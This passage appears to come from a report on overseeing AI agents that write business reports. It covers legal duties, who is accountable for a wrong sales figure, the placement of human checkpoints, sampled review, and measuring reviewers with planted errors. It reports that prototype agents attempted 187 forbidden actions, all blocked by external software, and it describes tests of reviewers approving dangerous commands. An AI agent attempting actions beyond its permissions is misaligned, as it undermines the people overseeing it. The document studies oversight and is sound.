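An internal sales memo doesn't need a label under this rule, since the Commission does not regard internal communications as published. The same applies to a consultant's advice to a client on how to comply with regulations. But the Commission does treat corporate reports with investor information on a listed company's website as published. If the company put the agent's account of northern sales in such a report, it would have to label the text or have a qualified person review it. The maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or 3%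 of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The rule lets the company choose between reviewing a report and labelling it, so it doesn't prohibit unedited delivery. A company could publish an unreviewed report with a clear label and comply with Article 50 even if some of the figures were wrong. Readers would know from the label that AI wrote the text, but the label wouldn't help them find the errors. Editorial responsibility can belong to a publishing company rather than an individual. The guidelines are the Commission's first interpretation of the rule, and the EU's Court of Justice may later interpret it differently.

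The table shows what would have to change for each of these rules to apply to the CFO's agent.

| Rule | What would bring the agent's work under it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.22(c) | It writes a specification for a drug. | The manufacturer's quality control unit |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | The company uses its text in a quarterly report filed with the SEC. | The chief executive and the CFO |
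| AI Act, Article 50 | The company publishes its text in an investor report in the EU. | The company, by reviewing or labelling the text |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | The company uses it to evaluate employees in the EU. | The provider, and the people in charge of oversight |

None of them covers the memo as long as the CFO uses it only to run the business, so the company can decide whether anyone checks the memo and who is responsible for it.

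### Why everyone has a reasonable excuse

If the company doesn't make that decision in advance, several people can honestly say that the wrong northern figure wasn't their responsibility.

| Who | What they controlled | Why they may not feel responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who set up the agent | Its instructions and choice of data | The agent worked correctly when the analyst tested it in June. |
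| The data team | The orders table | Nobody told the team that an agent was using the table for a memo to the CFO. |
| The vendor | The model and the software around it | The vendor had no way to know that the company had changed how it stored orders. |
| The CFO | The decision to drop the editor, and the use of the figure | The CFO had no access to the query and no reason to doubt the result. |

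These excuses are more convincing than they would be for a memo that a person wrote. An analyst who queried the orders table every month might have noticed the new rows or heard about them from the data team. The analyst in this example only wrote instructions in June, and may have moved to another job by November. The agent used the table without talking to the data team, so neither side learned about the other's change.

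An execution trace can help identify the cause of a problem, but it can't show whether the data team should have announced the change or whether the analyst should have planned for it. If the company never assigned those duties, it can't work them out from the trace.

A company can sensibly give each duty to whoever can most easily find that kind of error. The data team could write a test for duplicate orders once and run it every month, while the CFO might need an hour and new access rights to find the same problem. The CFO is better placed to say whether "sales" means orders or invoices, and needs to say it only once. Someone who speaks to customers is most likely to notice that the memo doesn't mention the customer who is leaving. The company can divide up these checks and still have one person answer the CFO's questions about the memo.

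### Whether the vendor pays

The company could try to recover its losses from the agent's vendor, but whether it can will depend largely on their contract. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, the EU's labelling rule places the legal duty on the company that uses the AI system, but customers expect the vendor to supply the tools and information they need to comply and, increasingly, an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses). DLA Piper advises drug manufacturers to check how their contracts with AI vendors address data integrity, validation, changes to the system and regulatory compliance.

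A company that contracts out work can still be responsible for preventing errors in it, even if the contract makes the other party pay for them. The FDA applies this principle to companies that hire contractors to make or test their drugs. In its letter to Purolea's owner, the FDA said the company was responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. The letter doesn't extend this to AI vendors, but the FDA gave no sign that Purolea could have defended itself by blaming the agent's maker.

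For the sales memo, even a generous indemnity might not help much. The other region spent the $200,000 on something that may have been useful, so to claim damages, the company would have to estimate how much more the northern promotion would have earned. The vendor could also argue that the company's own data team caused the duplicates. Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government was simpler because the client had paid a known price for a finished report. An internal memo has no price, so there may be nothing obvious to refund.

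### Does naming an owner solve the problem?

A common proposal is to give every agent-written report an accountable owner. The CFO then knows whom to call about an odd figure, and the owner has a reason to learn how the agent works before anything goes wrong. If responsibility is shared, everyone in the table above can wait for someone else to act. The results from Wiles and colleagues give this some support. Where managers shifted responsibility from themselves to an "AI employee", they also caught fewer errors, although the experiment can't show that the shift caused the misses.

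The Purolea case is evidence both for and against the proposal. The regulations made a quality unit responsible for approving specifications, so the FDA could state exactly which duty the company had neglected. But those regulations were already in force when nobody at Purolea reviewed the documents, so naming a responsible unit didn't prevent the failure.

The main objection to naming an owner is that the person may have no real control. The researcher Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the means to prevent it. An owner who can't open the sales database or delay the memo is no better able than the CFO to find the double-counted orders. The owner's name on the memo may even make things worse if the CFO takes it to mean that someone has checked the figures.

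The problem grows with the number of reports. Suppose a company makes one manager responsible for 200 reports a week, each similar to the sales memo, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours. In one eight-hour day a week, the manager could check 16 reports, or 8% of them. At the 2% error rate assumed for the memo, the 200 reports would contain about 160 errors. At the 41% catch rate from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the manager would find about five errors in the 16 checked reports and still be responsible for the other 155.

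*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* warns that colleagues can see an employee who works with AI as mainly responsible for the result. A company could therefore satisfy its board by naming an owner for the reports, while barely changing its error rate. This would also suit whoever decided to save money on reviewers, since that person's name wouldn't be on the reports.

These objections apply to owners without power, and the legal rules generally give power to the people they hold responsible. The FDA's rule gives the quality unit the power to reject a specification as well as the duty to approve it. The European Commission says editorial control includes the authority to approve, alter or reject the text. Under Article 14, when certain high-risk systems identify a person from biometric data, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority"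 must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Section 302 makes executives responsible for controls they have the power to design.

A company can apply the same test to the owner of the sales memo by asking whether they could have prevented the November error. The owner would have needed access to the orders table and the general ledger, enough knowledge of the business to question the result, time to do so, and permission to hold the memo back. If the company refused to provide any of these, it is unfair to blame the owner for missing the error, and better to ask who made that decision.

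Unedited delivery fails this test by definition, so it would be unfair to blame the owner for not catching November's error before it reached the CFO. The owner can still answer for decisions before and after delivery, such as which definition of "sales" the agent uses, whether it tests for duplicates, and how quickly the company corrects a mistake. The person who chose to do without a final check is responsible for that choice. In this example that was the CFO, who should therefore tell the board about the choice as well as the wrong figure.

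## Where should human checkpoints go, and what should they require?

A checkpoint is a point where work stops until someone completes a specific task, such as reviewing a draft. The sales memo lost its only checkpoint when the CFO stopped using an editor. The company could go back to having an editor read the finished memo, but by then the agent has chosen what "sales" means and which tables to query. An editor who disagrees with either choice has to send the whole memo back. Checking those choices earlier takes less time and can prevent the same error in every later memo.

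### Five possible checkpoints

The times in this table are rough estimates for the sales memo. A company with messier data would need longer.

| Checkpoint | Errors it can stop | What the reviewer needs to see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and definitions | A correct figure under the wrong definition, or a report on the wrong question | The CFO's request, the agent's interpretation, and the total under each plausible definition | An hour once, then a few minutes after any change |
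| Choice of sources | Outdated or duplicated data, figures copied from unchecked memos, a missing source | Each source's owner, date and known problems, and any source the agent couldn't open | Two hours once, then half an hour when a source changes |
| Draft | Wrong figures, unsupported causes, omissions, misleading emphasis | The draft with each claim linked to its evidence, and a list of failed queries | 30 to 80 minutes a month |
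| Release | The wrong version or recipient, edits made after the review, unresolved doubts | The final text, any changes since the review, open doubts and the list of recipients | Five minutes a month, plus waiting time |
| Follow-up | Repeats of an error and its spread to other documents | Later corrections to the data, readers' questions, and the decisions that relied on the memo | Half an hour a month |

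Settling definitions is probably the best use of the CFO's time. If the agent reports that November sales were $12.3 million by orders and $11.8 million by invoices, the CFO can see that the choice matters and make it once. People also seem to look harder at this kind of question than at small requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they find.

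The source checkpoint can prevent omissions that are hard to notice in a draft. A reviewer who asks where a customer's notice of termination would appear may discover that the agent never searches the inbox that receives it. Reviewers have to repeat the check when a source changes. A review in June couldn't have found the duplicated orders, because the data team didn't change the table until October. A program that counts the rows for each order could have alerted someone.

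Reading the draft takes the most time because someone has to do it every month. Checking all 40 claims takes about 80 minutes, while the 16 checks described earlier take about half an hour. The draft stage is also the best time to judge whether the distributor's postponed order explains the fall in the north.

The release checkpoint mainly ensures that the version sent is the one the editor approved. Without it, the agent could update two paragraphs after the editor signs off, and the CFO would receive text that nobody has reviewed. Software can compare the approved version with the one about to be sent and return any changes to the editor.

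Follow-up can find errors that nobody could see before delivery. If someone had compared the November memo with the general ledger in mid-December, the company would have discovered the double counting two months sooner.

### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than most finance teams do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers into themes.

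Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One said he wrote the central piece of code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding the task.

Developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Their tasks were usually short, often under a minute, so there was little to watch. People who give an agent several hours of work may need to check on it more often.

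The developers discussed reviewing finished code more than any other form of oversight, and how closely they reviewed it depended on the job. One developer read every line of code for an established system because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

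They also took four shortcuts in these reviews:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the output or the agent's summary.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". An editor who knows nothing about the northern market can read the distributor explanation just as carefully and learn just as little about whether it is correct.

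Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary when there is more output than anyone can read. They didn't measure whether any of these strategies caught more errors, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company. The interviews are still useful for placing checkpoints because they show experienced users putting effort into instructions and plans so they have less to repair later.

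### Fixed and triggered reviews

A company can build checkpoints into the software so that the agent can't skip them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design for applications in which agents do the central reasoning. People first write a specification that lists the agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. It also states which actions always need a person's review and when an agent may ask for one. When an agent attempts an action that needs review, separate software between the agents and their tools pauses the action, shows a person what the agent proposes and the context, then records the person's decision and follows it.

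This design fixes some reviews in advance. In one of the paper's two scenarios, an agent recommends evacuating several city blocks after an industrial accident. The incident commander, who must approve every evacuation order, sees the assessments behind this one and adds another block before approving it. Agents dispatch standard equipment without asking for approval.

An agent can also request a review when it is uncertain, and the program that coordinates the agents can request one when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. In the paper's purchasing scenario, agents place routine orders themselves, but a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director. If the purchasing agent repeatedly comes close to revealing confidential information, the program can lower the maximum value of contracts the agent may agree to alone.

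For the sales memo, the fixed rule could be that the email tool won't send anything until the editor approves it. Triggers for a closer look could include a failed query, a new column in the orders table, a mismatch with the general ledger, or an explanation with no evidence attached. Ordinary code should check for most of these triggers, because an agent that doesn't realise it has misunderstood "sales" won't ask for help.

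Luo and Leon-Garcia built a small prototype and ran it 150 times across three scenarios. In half the runs, they showed every agent all the tools, including ones it had no permission to use. The agents attempted 187 forbidden actions in those runs, and the software blocked them all. This is a good reason to enforce the release checkpoint outside the agent instead of just telling the agent to wait.

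The prototype's purchasing scenario generated an average of 9.3 requests for review per run. With that workload, a real procurement director might soon start approving requests without much thought. The prototype provides no evidence about human judgement, though, because a script approved every request.

Reviewers also need more options than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for confirmation or hand control to a person, who can change the details or add context before the agent continues. With the second option, the memo's editor could replace orders with invoices and let the agent recalculate.

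### A rule for choosing the level of review

In a full review, a person checks every claim that could change the reader's decision, and looks for omissions, before the report goes out. In a sampled review, the person checks only some claims, or only some reports. The choice between these and unedited delivery depends on the cost of a mistake, how easily the company can reverse it, how new the report is, and how much of it software can check. Where the law doesn't already require a review, a company could use this rule:

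- **Full review** if the reader will use the report for a decision that would be expensive and hard to reverse. New kinds of report also need it, as do the first few issues after a change to the agent, its sources or its definitions.
- **Sampled review before delivery** if mistakes could be costly but the company could reverse them, or if the report contains explanations or recommendations that software can't check. The sample should always include those explanations and recommendations.
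- **Unedited delivery** only if mistakes would be cheap and easy to reverse, the agent has already produced the same report reliably, and software can check nearly every claim.

Nobody appears to have tested this rule, and each company would have to decide what counts as expensive. The reasoning is that stakes and reversibility determine how much harm a missed error does, while novelty makes errors more likely. Checkability determines how many errors software can find without a person.

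### What a sample can show

If one of the memo's 40 claims is wrong and an editor checks 10 at random, there is a 25% chance that the sample includes the wrong claim. A sample is more likely to include an error when the memo has more of them.

| Wrong claims among the 40 | Chance that a random 10 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 7 (for example, all the figures from one faulty query) | 89% |

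The editor still has to recognise the error. If that happens 41% of the time, as in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the chance of finding a single error falls from 25% to about 10%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch one decisive mistake in a single memo.

Checking a random sample of claims helps estimate how often the agent is wrong. If each claim has an independent 4.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 60 claims is 0.951^60, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 60 claims can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

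To show that the error rate is below 1%, an editor would have to check about 300 claims and find no errors. That is seven and a half memos, or ten hours of checking at two minutes per claim. For 19 memos in 20 to be free of errors, the rate would have to be 0.13%. Showing that would take about 2,300 claims with no errors, or nearly five years of monthly memos if the editor checked every claim.

A clean sample can also mislead. If the true error rate is 2%, there is a 30% chance that 60 claims contain no errors. If the editor recognises only 41% of errors, finding none in 60 claims shows only that the true rate is probably below 12%. Claims from the same query also provide less evidence, so the sample should cover different queries and months.

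An editor who wants to improve this month's memo should check the types of claims most likely to be wrong. With the error rates assumed earlier (8% for explanations, 2% for claims from the web and 0.5% for company figures), the seven explanations and three of the web claims would contain an average of 0.62 errors, about three times the 0.2 expected in ten random claims. But that selection would exaggerate the agent's overall error rate, so a company that also wants to track the rate needs to check a few random claims as well.

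### Using planted errors to estimate what reviewers miss

The finance team can estimate how many errors its editor misses by planting some itself. Suppose it plants one false claim in each of ten memos, and the editor finds six of the planted errors and three real ones. This suggests the editor catches 60% of errors, so the memos contained about five real errors (3/0.6) and the editor missed about two.

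Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of an editor's catch rate. If an editor finds six of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would mean between about three and 11 real errors.

The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A revenue figure with an extra zero is too easy to spot, so the team should plant the kinds of mistake the agent actually makes, such as replacing invoices with orders or deleting the sentence about the departing customer. Software must hold each memo until someone has removed the planted error, so that the error doesn't reach an executive. Using old memos would avoid that risk, although the editor might remember them.

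Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may start to focus on whatever is measured. If every planted error is a wrong number, a reviewer who wants a good score will check the numbers and skip the explanations.

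### Three documents

A weekly metrics digest might list 20 figures, such as website visits and open support tickets, for a team that glances at it on Monday. Software can compare every figure with its source, and a mistake would do little harm. Under the rule, someone should fully review the first three issues. If all 60 figures are right, later issues can go out unedited. Checking five figures a week from then on takes about ten minutes each week and brings the total checked to 300 after 48 weeks. If a manager wants to close a support office because of the digest, someone should first check the figures behind that decision.

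The sales memo needs a sampled review in most months. The editor checks all seven explanations and all five web claims, and compares one figure from each of the four queries with the general ledger. They also look up the 20 largest customers in case the memo has left something out. The review takes about 45 minutes. It would have exposed November's double counting if the editor had chosen a figure from the faulty query that included a large order.

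That level of review isn't enough when the CFO is about to move $200,000 out of the north. Someone then has to check every claim that supports the decision, including the northern revenue figure. Since the editor may not know what the CFO is planning, the CFO has to ask for this review, or company policy has to require it for any spending decision above a certain amount.

Suppose another agent recommends buying a competitor for $40 million. The company can't easily undo the purchase, it has never bought this business before, and the recommendation depends on forecasts that nobody can confirm by looking them up. The recommendation therefore needs a full review, with people at all five checkpoints. Executives should first agree whether they are asking about buying this competitor or about the best way to enter its market. A finance specialist then decides which accounts and contracts the agent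 can rely on, and flags any forecasts that come from the seller.

When an agent recommends buying a competitor, two people should review the draft, one who understands the finances and one who knows the competitor's customers. Each should write down what they would pay before reading the agent's figure. A named executive should release the recommendation only when the reviewers have resolved their doubts or put them in the document. After the purchase, someone should compare the forecasts with the results. Checking 10 of 40 claims at random would miss a single decisive error three times out of four. Six working days of review would cost a tiny fraction of the purchase price.

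### What a reviewer should do besides approve

Since a recorded approval is no evidence of a careful review, the company could require four more things for the sales memo:

- The reviewer opens the source behind each claim in the sample, and the system records which sources they opened.
- The reviewer lists the changes they made, or writes that they made none.
- The reviewer records any doubts, such as an explanation they couldn't confirm, and unresolved doubts appear in the memo.
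- The reviewer can stop the memo, and it stays unsent until they release it.

Opening a source doesn't prove that someone read it, but a record of 16 opened sources is better evidence of review than a click. Recording doubts lets the editor release a useful memo without pretending to be certain. For example, the CFO might read, "The finance team could not confirm why northern sales fell." The editor's power to stop the memo means little if the sales director can punish the editor for using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the output.

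The approval screen also has to show what the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to "run send_email" would be equally uninformative. The editor should see that the memo will go to the CFO and that it puts northern revenue 7% above plan.

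Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. An editor could spend five minutes writing down the month's three most important sales events and a likely range for northern revenue. An editor who wrote "our largest customer is leaving" would then notice that the memo doesn't mention it.

The evidence for this kind of prompt is mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks that an AI had already planned and drafted. Three of the drafts contained a planted error. After seeing each draft, some participants answered a question about what the AI had assumed, others answered one about what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and the rest answered both or neither.

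People asked to consider the AI's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those asked to consider a changed step, but none of the questions did significantly better than asking nothing. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than asking nothing. Everyone saw the draft before answering, so the experiment didn't test whether it helps to commit to a judgement before seeing it.

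Ghosh and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. The designs that worked best also tended to frustrate people. Writing down expectations before reading the sales memo takes little enough effort to try, and planting errors would show whether it helps.

### What an unedited report should tell its reader

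If nobody reviews a report, its reader should know that before reading the figures. A label for the metrics digest could read:

> An AI agent wrote this digest on 7 December from data up to 6 December. No person has checked it. Software matched all 20 figures to the company's databases. It did not check whether the figures use the right definitions. Please ask the finance manager before using the digest to approve spending.

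The label covers who wrote the digest, what people and software checked, what they didn't check, how old the data is, and whom to ask. It avoids the word "verified" because many readers would think a person had looked at the digest. Luo and Leon-Garcia similarly recommend labelling agents' output with its origin and information about its reliability, so that people and other agents can trace it later.

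A partly reviewed memo needs a more specific label than "Reviewed by finance", which would be misleading if the editor had checked only 16 of the 40 claims. The memo could mark each claim as checked by a person, checked by software or unchecked. If someone copies the northern revenue figure into a board paper, they should copy its mark too.

A reader who sees the same warning label every week may stop noticing it, and a label doesn't help a CFO who has no time to check anything. But it does make it harder for anyone to assume that a colleague has already checked.

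### When checkpoints become routine

A strong objection to checkpoints is that people get used to them. In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent, which regularly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one requested command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

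An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so adding their approval would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and it has an interest in fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Software may be good at recognising dangerous commands, but the memo's worst errors may be omissions, which it can't detect. Even so, the results are a good reason not to ask an editor to approve every query. Too many checkpoints can make all of them ineffective. In the file incidents described above, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

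People can approve more actions without looking and still pay attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often. These users may have learned when to step in, but a company can't assume its own reviewers have. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests can make reviewers less careful long before any failure reveals the problem.

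There is less evidence on how much reviewing one person can do. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group and University of California, Riverside survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% had experienced mental fatigue from it, and people who used several tools or supervised several agents were most at risk. According to Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry*, work that involved a lot of AI oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload.

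These are associations in a survey, and people who supervise several agents may have harder jobs anyway. The survey also doesn't establish how many reports a person can safely review in a day, but a company could look for that limit by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in their first and last reports of the day. If the rate drops, it should give them fewer reports, more breaks or a second reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The memo's editor could compile the northern figures by hand once a quarter, which would keep the editor in practice and provide an independent check.

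### When there isn't time to review

A tight deadline can make even a well-designed checkpoint ineffective. If the CFO expects the memo at nine and the agent finishes at ten to nine, the editor will probably approve it without reading much of it. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that time pressure makes reviews worse, and in their evacuation scenario, the commander has limited time to respond.

For a scheduled report, the company can often avoid the problem by starting the agent earlier. If the agent takes ten minutes to write the memo, it can run at three the previous afternoon and leave the editor time to check it. The memo will miss a few hours of data, which rarely matters in a monthly summary. Reviews of definitions and sources don't have to happen on the day of delivery.

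The company also has to decide beforehand what happens if the editor doesn't finish checking a report in time. An acquisition recommendation should wait. The metrics digest can go out with its usual label. The sales memo could go out at nine with the figures the editor has checked, and the explanations could follow in the afternoon. If the CFO needs the whole memo immediately, the editor should mark the rest as unchecked instead of approving it. The CFO can then put off any decision that depends on it.
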